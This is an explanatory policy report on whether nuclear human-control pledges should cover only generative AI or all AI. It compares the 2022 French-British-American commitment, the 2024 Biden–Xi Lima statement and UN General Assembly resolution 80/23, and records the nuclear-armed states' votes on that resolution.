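# Should Nuclear Human-Control Pledges Cover Generative AI or All AI?

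## What is a nuclear human-control pledge, and what kinds of AI could it cover?

A nuclear human-control pledge is a statement, resolution or law in which a state promises that humans will control some part of the use of nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made such a pledge together in 2022. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made another when they met in November 2024. Artificial intelligence prompted most of these pledges, although militaries had automated parts of their nuclear systems decades earlier. How much a pledge covers depends on which machines and which steps towards a nuclear launch it mentions.

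### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control, which specialists often call NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that warn leaders, let them decide and carry their orders to the weapons. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that together these systems must meet an "always/never" requirement, meaning that the weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire by accident or without that order.

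If another country fired missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations would pass the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Radar would detect a long-range missile roughly ten minutes after launch, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch procedure. The delay matters because the warning system gets much of its reliability from comparing two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. A fault that causes a false reading in an infrared satellite will probably not cause one in a radar.

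Staff at the command centres then judge how confident they are that the attack is real. If the threat looks serious, officers bring increasingly senior people into a conference, and eventually the president. Advisers describe the situation, and the head of Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, would probably present the options. Most of these come from a prepared menu called the "black book". Planners can also build a new option during the crisis, but they only have time for a small one, and lawyers still have to review it.

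The US president alone decides whether to order a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority. A missile from Russian territory could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about 15. Some analysts estimate that, after time for warning and launch procedures, the president would have less than ten minutes to hear the briefing, decide and give the order.

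The president reads out a code from a card to confirm their identity. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews check the message against codes from a locked safe. Crews of land-based missiles type the plan number into computers that aim the missiles, then turn their keys together at the launch time. Five two-person crews watch over each squadron of 50 missiles, and the keys of two crews are enough to launch them. Land-based missiles can launch within two minutes of the order reaching the crews and submarine missiles in about 15, and neither can be recalled after launch.

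Humans all along this chain exercise different kinds of control. A launch crew underground has almost no way of knowing why an order came, as Knight-Boyle points out, and has to presume that it is lawful. Keeping humans in launch crews therefore guards against a forged or accidental order but does very little about a mistaken one. The warning staff, the advisers and the president, higher up the chain, judge whether the attack is real and whether to answer it.

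Other countries have different arrangements. In India, for instance, a political council authorises nuclear use. Definitions of "NC3" vary too. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition includes planning, decision-making and the management of forces. A pledge about "NC3" could therefore cover more in the United States than in China.

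### The kinds of AI

Rule-based automation is software that follows conditions written by people and learns nothing from data. It is already part of nuclear command and control. A background paper by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited here as SIPRI (2024), traces its use in the United States and the Soviet Union back to the Cold War. The software uses sensor readings to identify a missile launch and its path, passes the result to human operators, and helps transmit launch orders. Engineers can trace what it does to a particular rule, but somebody has to rewrite the rules whenever conditions change.

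Most of the newer systems use machine learning, in which an algorithm finds statistical patterns in data and applies them to new cases. A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. One trained on infrared recordings could label a flash "missile launch" or "no launch" for the warning staff.

Generative AI means models trained to produce new content, such as text, images or code. A language model like the one behind ChatGPT could condense a night's intelligence reports into one page for the advisers' conference. SIPRI found that branches of the US military were already testing language models for summarising text and for wargames, outside the nuclear chain. These models sometimes invent facts and present them fluently, and a tired reader with only ten minutes may not notice.

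A foundation model is a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, usually by training it further on a smaller, more specialised data set. One office could use such a model to predict faults in the communications network, and another could use the same model to translate intercepted messages. Many foundation models are generative, but "foundation" refers to the breadth of the training, while "generative" refers to the kind of output. An engineer can, for example, turn a foundation model into a plain classifier.

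A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data. An analyst could give it a satellite picture, a radar track and a written report and ask whether they are consistent. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools. An agent asked for a new strike option could search a target database, calculate flight times and file a draft plan for the planners and lawyers. It could also send the order if somebody connected it to the message system.

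A single product can be several of these things at once, so the labels are awkward for lawyers to use. "AI" also has no universally agreed definition. SIPRI counts rule-based systems as AI, as do Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. By that definition, a pledge about "AI" covers launch-detection software that long predates machine learning. A reader who thinks of AI as something that learns from data would think the pledge excludes that software.

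Nuclear programmes are secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the newer technology is in the launch chain today. Mishra and Reiner describe the AI in nuclear command and control as narrow tools for bounded tasks, such as Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 sensors for the North American air-defence command. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun. Their evidence is thin, consisting largely of commanders' statements about their plans and of partnerships in which AI companies and American nuclear laboratories test models for research and security risks. Such testing does not show that models are being put into the warning system. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear operations were "taking a back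 seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, though some work continued on matters such as cybersecurity. On the public record, rule-based software and narrow learning systems are in use, while generative models in the launch chain are mostly a prospect.

### Technology scope and function scope

The technology scope of a pledge is the range of systems it covers: generative AI, say, or all AI, or every automated system. Its function scope is the range of steps it covers, such as informing a decision, making it or carrying it out. A pledge can be wide in one respect and narrow in the other, as two invented sentences show:

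> "We will not use generative AI to inform, make or carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons."
>
> "We will not let any automated system make a decision to use nuclear weapons."

The ban on generative AI and the ban on automated decisions each forbid some systems that the other allows. A language model that summarises warning reports for the president breaks the ban on generative AI, but the ban on automated decisions allows it because the president still decides. A rule-based trigger that fires missiles when sensors register nuclear explosions and the capital stops answering contains no generative AI, so only the ban on automated decisions forbids it. Both bans allow a classifier that labels infrared flashes for a human officer.

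Governments have been vaguest about which functions a pledge covers. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but they find that no state has fully explained which actions that includes. This omission could be serious. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false. If software had been in Petrov's place and had passed the alarm upwards, Soviet leaders would still have made the decision themselves, so a pledge limited to "the decision" would not have been broken.

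Drafters cannot fix this just by listing the steps, because the steps overlap. In a simplified example from Saltini and colleagues, data on a detected launch goes into the software that assesses the threat, and the results of both steps change the list of targets. A single predictive model could do part of the work at every stage. The steps would be even less separate under the pressure of a real crisis.

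### What each kind of text binds a state to do

Human-control pledges come in four legal forms, and the form affects how far anyone can rely on the words.

A joint political statement is a text that several governments issue together without making a treaty. Parliaments do not ratify it, and a government that breaks it normally damages its reputation and loses some of its partners' trust. In 1974, however, the International Court of Justice held that France had legally bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court looked for an intention to be bound, so a joint statement can acquire legal force if its wording and circumstances show that intention. Most governments that choose this form do so to avoid legal obligations.

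A summit readout, which is one government's published account of a meeting, is weaker. Leaders do not sign it, and the other government usually publishes its own, which may differ in wording or leave a point out. In 1994 the same court treated the minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain as a binding agreement, but the foreign ministers had signed those minutes and recorded commitments in them. A readout is better evidence that a leader accepted a principle than of the exact terms.

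On disarmament, the UN Charter allows the General Assembly only to make recommendations, so its resolutions do not bind even the states that vote for them. They are useful partly because the votes show which states support the wording and which object. Repeated resolutions with very wide support can also help to show that a rule of customary law exists. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to draw that conclusion from a long series of Assembly resolutions, because many states had voted against them or abstained. Opposition from the nuclear-armed states would similarly weaken a human-control resolution as evidence of customary law.

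An act of Congress is law, though only for the United States, and a later Congress can repeal it. A bill has no force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or until two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Within an act, one section may forbid spending on a certain system while another only states a policy. The Congressional Research Service describes section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which deals with AI and nuclear safeguards, as containing a policy statement. Congress has the most leverage over spending, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the sustainment and modernisation of nuclear command and control to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Its power over the launch decision is less certain, because whether it can constitutionally limit the president's authority to launch is unresolved, according to the Federation of American Scientists'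 *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*. A rule about which machines the military may buy is probably easier to defend constitutionally than a rule about what the president may order.

None of this creates an international obligation. Cortino and Murphy found in May 2026 that no legal framework required nuclear-armed states to keep a "human in the loop", the common phrase for a person with authority over the use of force. Later that year, Perry World House, a global-affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observed that governments readily disavow algorithms that could launch nuclear weapons on their own but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

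### Naming too little or too much

Most pledges have little legal force, so their effect depends on their wording. One drafting mistake is to name only generative AI. Such a pledge would not cover a classifier connected to a launch system, or whatever kinds of AI come after generative models, so a government could keep it and still let a machine make the launch decision.

A pledge against every automated system at every step would fail because it is too broad. It would forbid the software that turns satellite signals into a warning, the automated transmission of orders and the computers that aim the missiles. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, according to Saltini and colleagues, so the ban would also affect ordinary military communications. States that already depend on this equipment would refuse to sign, or would sign and ignore the pledge. A workable pledge needs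 wording that prohibits any machine, whatever its design, from launching nuclear weapons without human authorization, but still permits automation such as radar software.

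## What did the 2022 and 2024 statements promise?

In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of both the steps that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons and those that carry it out. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over only the decision itself. The sentences containing these commitments don't mention AI, although American officials have presented both as rules for it.

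### The 2022 sentence

*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) contains the earlier promise. France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote this three-page working paper for a conference in New York reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Five members of that treaty count as nuclear-weapon states, and the others agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and the paper is mainly about arms control, nuclear threats and the danger of war through misunderstanding. Its fifth paragraph lists nine ways to reduce nuclear risk that the conference could endorse. In the seventh, the three governments undertake to keep "human control and involvement" in every action that is "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use, or "employment", of nuclear weapons.

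The paper does not mention artificial intelligence, algorithms or automation, so its promise applies to any technology. ItSovers a language model, a classifier or a 1970s circuit equally if the machine takes a covered step out of human hands. How much the promise forbids depends on which functions it covers, and the wording on that is loose.

The item opens with "Consistent with long-standing policy", so the three governments were describing what they believed they already did. Outsiders cannot infer from it that any of them changed a system or cancelled a project.

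"Informing" is the broadest word. Infrared satellites and radar inform a president's decision, as do the officers who judge how far to trust the readings, the advisers in the emergency conference and the planners who wrote the options in the black book. Intelligence reports from months before the crisis also inform it, and the sentence sets no time limit. "Executing" covers the work after the decision, from encoding the order to turning the keys.

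The governments mention informing and executing decisions but leave out the step in between, which is making the decision. They presumably thought that only a human could make a "sovereign" decision. Two items earlier they promise a "deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information", which only makes sense if leaders decide. A government could read the sentence literally and argue that it doesn't require a human to make the decision, but that argument would be strained.

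The word "critical" matters more, because it determines which steps need a human. Suppose a classifier labels an infrared flash as a missile launch, and an officer then reviews the label. Under the text, one government could treat the labelling as the critical action and require a human to control it, while another could treat the officer's review as the critical action and let the classifier run by itself. Without a limit like this, the three governments would already have been breaking their promise when they made it, since satellites, radars and message systems do much of their work automatically. A more exact text would include an explicit exception for ordinary automation. "Critical" serves the same purpose, but each government decides in secret what it exempts.

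"Control and involvement" has a similar weakness, because the drafters gave no test for either term. The "and" means that a critical action needs both. An officer who forwards a computer's threat assessment with one click is involved. To be in control, the officer would also need time to check the assessment, access to the sensor data behind it and the authority to stop it.

### Where the wording came from and where it went

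A year earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, had proposed a pledge that named AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021) recommended a public statement that only humans, and never "an AI-enabled or autonomous system", may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission wanted the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an American administration's nuclear policy, and it wanted Russia and China to say the same. In a footnote, it favoured using AI in nuclear command and control for early warning, launch detection and merging data from several sensors, which might weed out false alarms.

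Unlike this proposal, the three governments' sentence does not name a technology, and it covers more functions, including the early-warning work in which the commission wanted more AI. The two positions are compatible as long as humans control what the AI contributes. But the existing American policy that the commission cited is much narrower than the "long-standing policy" in the 2022 paper. It requires the president's explicit authorisation for nuclear use but does not cover who or what informs the president.

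Britain made its own promise about AI in June 2022. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), a collection of official statements, quotes the British defence AI strategy, which guarantees human political control of the country's nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The government thus did not rule out AI in those systems and promised only that politicians would stay in control of the weapons.

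The Biden administration published its Nuclear Posture Review in October 2022, two months after the NPT conference opened. In it, the administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This wording closes a small gap in the joint text by identifying who decides. It also covers the decision to stop, which the joint text covers only if "employment" includes ending the use of nuclear weapons. But it replaces "control and involvement" with "in the loop", a phrase from a different field. In the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association cites, a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise the specific targets it engages. That definition suits a missile battery, but it doesn't help decide whether an intelligence officer who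 reads a summary of intercepted messages is in the loop, because the officer selects no targets.

In February 2023 the US State Department included the joint sentence in the first version of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines that it presented at a conference in The Hague. The sentence kept its 2022 wording, except that "States should" replaced "we will". Journalists interpreted it differently. The Washington Examiner, in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, took it to mean that AI should not control critical actions. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described a ban on the technology "having any involvement in nuclear weapons employment". The second reading is much stricter, and the sentence does not support it, since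 a human can control an action while using AI to perform it. The mistake is understandable, because in a declaration about AI, "human involvement" looks like the opposite of "AI involvement".

No other country publicly signed the February version. When the United States relaunched the declaration in November 2023 with more than 30 endorsing states, it no longer included the sentence on nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce the final text, and none of its ten measures mentions nuclear weapons. Steene, a Pentagon adviser who worked on the declaration, does not discuss the deletion in their commentary. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes it to many signatories' reluctance to agree to limits on nuclear weapons, which they thought would legitimise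 the weapons. Depp does not identify those states or quote any of them, but the account is plausible because it would explain why the negotiators removed the subject altogether instead of softening the wording.

The final declaration still has some bearing on nuclear systems because its measures apply to military AI in general. They include senior oversight of "high-consequence applications", training against automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine too readily) and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. A state that put a classifier into its warning network would have to follow these measures, but they would not require it to keep a human in control of any particular nuclear step.

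Depp urged the United States to find a better venue for the sentence, and within six months it had one, the September 2024 summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit produced a Blueprint for Action that calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement, and then repeats the 2022 formula. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan endorsed it. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the nonbinding text, and China did not. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most of the 60 had none. Either the objection that Depp described had weakened, or the states that held it did not endorse the Blueprint.

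News coverage again simplified the sentence. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024) described the Blueprint as a ban in its headline. GZERO shortened its quotation to "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", omitting the words "critical to informing and executing". Without them, the promise appears to cover every action connected with nuclear use, including those that "critical" was meant to exempt.

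### Whether the three governments still affirm it

The Trump administration has kept most of the American version. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the administration promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use and for executing them. The report omits the phrase "all actions critical to". This may have widened the promise, because the government can no longer exempt a step by calling it uncritical. It may equally have weakened the promise, because the 2022 review required a human for each critical action, while the 2026 wording might require only one human somewhere in the process of informing the decisions and one somewhere in the process of executing them.

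American support for the idea no longer extends to the REAIM meetings. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign the declaration, as RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* (2026) reported, citing Reuters. France and the United Kingdom were among the 35 signatories.

In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, France affirms the August 2022 commitment by referring to it in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

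The British position is harder to establish. The UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) does not use the human-control formula in its passages on deterrence policy and risk reduction, where it would fit naturally. Those passages say instead that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons and that this "ensures that political control is always maintained". The online summary of the final version, the UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026), does not mention human control either, although it is only two paragraphs long. The Arms Control Association's list of British statements, last reviewed in July 2026, ends with the Seoul Blueprint. This evidence suggests that when British officials choose their own words, they prefer to talk about who authorises a launch, a narrower matter than who informs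 and executes it. It does not amount to a withdrawal of the commitment.

### The Lima sentence of 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. In the White House readout, both affirm a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official English readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same phrase. Han and Yang, reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, wrote the Chinese-language account. A few hours after the first readout, a ministry spokesperson added *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The Chinese government's website also carried a two-sentence brief, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024). The five accounts agree on the principle of human control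 but differ in how closely they connect it with AI.

| Version | AI in the nuclear sentence? | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|
| White House readout | No | AI safety before it, prudent development of military AI after it |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, English readout | No | International cooperation on AI before it; nothing on military AI |
| Han and Yang, in Chinese | Yes, earlier in the same sentence | The sentence begins with AI governance and ends with nuclear weapons |
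| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, spokesperson's overview | Yes, later in the same sentence | The sentence continues with prudence in developing military AI |
| Xinhua brief | Yes, as the alternative to human control | Human control "instead of AI" |

In the Chinese-language account, the clause on nuclear weapons comes last in a long sentence about AI governance, UN resolutions on AI and international cooperation. A Chinese reader would naturally take it as one more point about AI. The clause is also slightly ambiguous grammatically. It can mean that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two countries should uphold a decision that humans control the use of these weapons. Both governments' English versions have the first meaning.

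Some observers thought the Chinese text showed reluctance. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited earlier reports that the United States had been pressing an unwilling China for such an agreement, and suggested that the ministry might have put the nuclear line at the end of the main text because of that reluctance. The earlier reports are better evidence than the line's position. The spokesperson's overview, published the same day, listed human control among the meeting's main "common understandings" and included the point about military AI that the first readout lacked. China is unlikely to have published the sentence again, with more about military AI, if it had wanted to play it down.

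Only the Xinhua brief directly contrasts human control with AI. It is a news agency's summary, not a record of what the leaders agreed, but it shows that Chinese state media understood the promise to be about AI.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, understood it the same way. In the White House transcript of a briefing in Lima, he called it "an important statement about the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine" and stressed that the United States and China had never made such a statement. He also told reporters that the American readout would record an agreement. But in the readout, the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain" human control, which commits neither leader to doing anything in particular.

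Sullivan was modest about the agreement, telling a reporter that nobody had been about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he thought human control was a good place to start because it was such a simple proposition. Asked whether China had changed its position since refusing the Seoul text two months earlier, he would say only that the two governments now had an agreement they had lacked at their previous summit, in Woodside, California, in 2023. There were no assurances that the incoming Trump administration would act on it.

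The setting and the briefing leave little doubt that AI was the reason for the Lima sentence, but they do not limit the sentence to AI. A government that wanted to keep a rule-based launch trigger could point to the surrounding sentences and argue that the leaders had only been discussing AI. The plain wording counts against that argument, because it requires human control and exempts no kind of machine. Because the sentence names no technology, it is broader on its face, but each government is also free to decide how much weight to give the context.

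### How the two sentences differ in practice

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would have allowed software to judge the 1983 alarm in Stanislav Petrov's place. Judging whether an attack is real would surely count as "critical to informing" a decision, so the 2022 sentence would have required a human to control it.

The Lima sentence permits a language model that summarises warning reports for the president's advisers. The 2022 sentence also permits it if a human has real control over the summary, for instance an analyst who compares it with the original reports and can hold it back. If the summary went straight to the advisers, whether the 2022 sentence permitted it would depend on whether the government regarded summarising as critical.

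The two promises also differ on what happens after the decision. Suppose an AI agent received the president's order, encoded it, sent it and launched the missiles without any crews. A human would have made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires, but the 2022 sentence would forbid the arrangement because no human would control the execution.

A rule-based trigger that a leader sets in advance to launch nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack is a harder case. The government could argue that a human controlled the decision because the leader chose the conditions and switched the system on. Critics would answer that nobody made a decision at the time of launch. The phrase "control over the decision" does not settle this dispute. The 2022 wording comes closer to settling it because it also requires human control and involvement in executing the decision, and a fully automatic launch has neither.

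The Lima sentence covers fewer functions than the 2022 sentence, but China agreed to it. The 2022 sentence came from a joint document by three allies with similar views. China rejected the Seoul text, which referred broadly to "informing and executing", and later accepted the Lima text, which covered only the decision. This sequence is only weak evidence that the difference in scope changed China's position. China may have objected to other parts of the Blueprint, which contained much besides the nuclear sentence, or it may have preferred to settle such things directly with a rival rather than in a meeting of 100 countries.

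### Was the Lima sentence a real step?

GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the 2024 statement a "big victory" for Biden because China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months. The Public's Radio (2024) emphasised that China had never said this before. VOV World (2024) described the statement as the first step of its kind on nuclear arms and AI, two subjects on which the countries had struggled to make progress, but added that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

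The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported in November 2026 that it was unclear whether the United States and China had taken any steps in line with their statement of two years earlier. The Arms Control Association regards the various national promises as "meaningful first steps", but it found in July 2026 that the nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major ones were not holding any talks about how to put the principle of human control into practice.

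Sullivan's own remarks could be used to argue that the sentence is empty. On this view, the leaders ruled out something that neither country was about to do, with no definition, inspection or timetable. They also did not address the uses of AI in warning and analysis, which are more likely to come first.

In its 2021 report, the commission conceded that nobody could verify such a promise, but argued that it could still be stabilising. It compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who act on mutual distrust do worse than if they had cooperated. A country may automate its launch system because it fears that a rival is doing the same and will be able to strike faster. It has less reason to automate if it is confident that the rival is keeping humans in charge. The argument is sound, but it depends on that confidence, and a single sentence in a summit readout provides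 very little. Countries would have more confidence if later leaders repeated the promise, or if they described which officials control which steps.

The commission also recognised a motive unrelated to rivals. A leadership might trust machines more than its own officers to carry out a launch order. The commission thought a political agreement was unlikely to remove that concern. The Lima sentence does not address it, because it covers only the decision, whereas the 2022 sentence also covers execution.

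The November statement was a real diplomatic step, because China accepted a principle that it had declined to endorse in Seoul in September and published the text itself in two languages. But the sentence rules out little beyond a system that decides on nuclear war by itself. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That dialogue would be an obvious place to agree on where "the decision" begins and ends.

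## Which international texts name AI, and how have nuclear-armed states responded?

On 1 December 2025, a year after the Lima meeting, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, demanding human control over all nuclear command systems, explicitly including those that contain AI. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, although several had already made similar pledges of their own. The American and Chinese leaders have since reached a vaguer understanding about AI in military decisions, and the fullest account of it comes from a television interview.

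### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico began consulting other governments about the text in July 2025 and submitted it in October. The other original sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the catalogue entry for the draft, the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). None of the six has nuclear weapons. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes the measure as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

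In paragraph 1 of the adopted resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means that AI is only an example, so the demand covers a message relay from the 1970s as well as a language model, and will cover future kinds of AI.

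The Assembly's demand is harder to interpret. The 2022 statement called for human control of certain actions, and the Lima statement for human control of a decision. The Assembly wants human control of systems, which is different because a person can configure a machine and be able to switch it off without controlling what it does at a given moment. A leader who set the conditions for a rule-based launch trigger could claim to control it, and an officer watching it from a console could claim to oversee it. The Assembly left out the word "critical", so a government cannot exempt a system by calling it unimportant. This probably adds little burden in practice, since radar software that operators supervise and can turn off would seem to meet the demand.

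The resolution does not mention early warning either. Countries define nuclear command and control differently, and a government with a narrow definition could argue that the resolution does not cover software that assesses alarms. The preamble counts against that argument. The Assembly expresses concern there about "distortions in decision-making environments" and about leaders having less time to respond, and a false or hasty warning can cause both problems.

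In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that command systems which integrate AI will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This is the nearest the resolution comes to ruling out a machine that launches by itself, and unlike the demand in paragraph 1, it concerns only systems that contain AI. The Assembly did not define AI, so the scope of such a policy depends on the definition a state uses. An analysis by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, defines AI in this context as systems trained on large datasets, as opposed to systems that follow pre-programmed rules. Under that definition, a state could publish the policy the Assembly wants and still keep a rule-based system that launches by itself, which it could not do under SIPRI's definition because that counts rule-based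 systems as AI.

Another gap is that the Assembly asked only "nuclear-weapon States" to publish anything. That is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's term for China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. If the Assembly used it in that sense, the request excludes India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The demand in paragraph 1 names no addressee, so it presumably applies to all nine nuclear-armed states.

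The Assembly also wants the published policies to "operationalize" human control, or explain how it works in practice. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy comes close to the affirmation the Assembly requested, but no state had fully explained how human control works in practice, according to Su and colleagues. Governments can withhold details because the resolution makes reporting to UN forums voluntary and includes a national security exception.

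The remaining two paragraphs are procedural. The Assembly stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and it puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its 2026 session. It did not create a working group or commission a report. When Mexico presented the draft, it assured the other delegations that the text had no budgetary implications and set up no new process, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). (The First Committee is where the Assembly's members deal with disarmament before the final vote.)

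### "Hallucinations" in the preamble

In the sixth paragraph of the preamble, the Assembly warns that malfunction, intrusion and various biases could make AI systems produce "hallucinations and flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs". Engineers use "hallucination" mainly for facts invented by language models and other generative systems. The paragraph also mentions training data, which implies machine learning, but malfunction and intrusion can affect any computer. The drafters seem to have listed familiar worries about AI without deciding which kind of system they meant. They added to the confusion by listing automation bias, which affects a machine's users, among the things that affect training data.

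This paragraph drew a separate vote and did worse than the resolution as a whole. In the committee, 94 states supported it, 8 opposed it and 47 abstained. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists the final figures as 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions, in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

Switzerland was among the abstainers in committee. Its delegate thought that the paragraph mixed general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI, and that it might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The paragraph does mix the two, but this matters little because it only gives reasons for the demand for human control, which still applies to a system that never hallucinates.

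The preamble also cites the earlier promises. It places the Lima sentence "in the context of" military AI, which is how American officials and Chinese state media had read it. The preamble credits the 2022 wording to France and the United Kingdom but omits the United States, the third country that wrote it.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all requested votes on the resolution or parts of it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

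| State | Final vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text does not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | Premature; mainly a matter for nuclear-armed states; no agreed definitions |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | No explanation |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS |
| India | Abstained | Concepts unsettled; AI may help; no technology should be stigmatised as a whole |
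| Pakistan | Abstained | Ignores nuclear risks of AI outside command systems, and differences between states |

### What they objected to

The three Western governments said in a joint statement, published as France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), that they could not support the resolution. They complained that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications and repeated their 2022 commitment. They did not object to the range of systems covered, the word "demands" or the General Assembly as a forum.

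In the statement of 31 October 2025, the British government repeated the full 2022 formula, although British officials writing on their own had preferred to discuss who authorises a launch. The Trump administration also joined the statement, so the Assembly's omission of the United States from the preamble was out of date by the day the committee voted, at the latest.

The complaint about benefits has some basis. The preamble mentions opportunities only for disarmament, such as using AI to verify that states have given up weapons, and contains nothing about better early warning or fewer false alarms. Mexico had a reason for this omission. According to the summary of the committee's debate in *Tech Won't Save Us* (Acheson, 2025), its delegate warned against "a narrative of the benefits" of military AI, arguing that talk of efficiency encourages more efficient militarisation. The disagreement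 was therefore real, but other governments that shared the Western complaint did not think it justified voting against the resolution. Australia wanted more balance, and Switzerland wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but both voted for it. Japan, an American ally, cited the balance of risks and opportunities and abstained.

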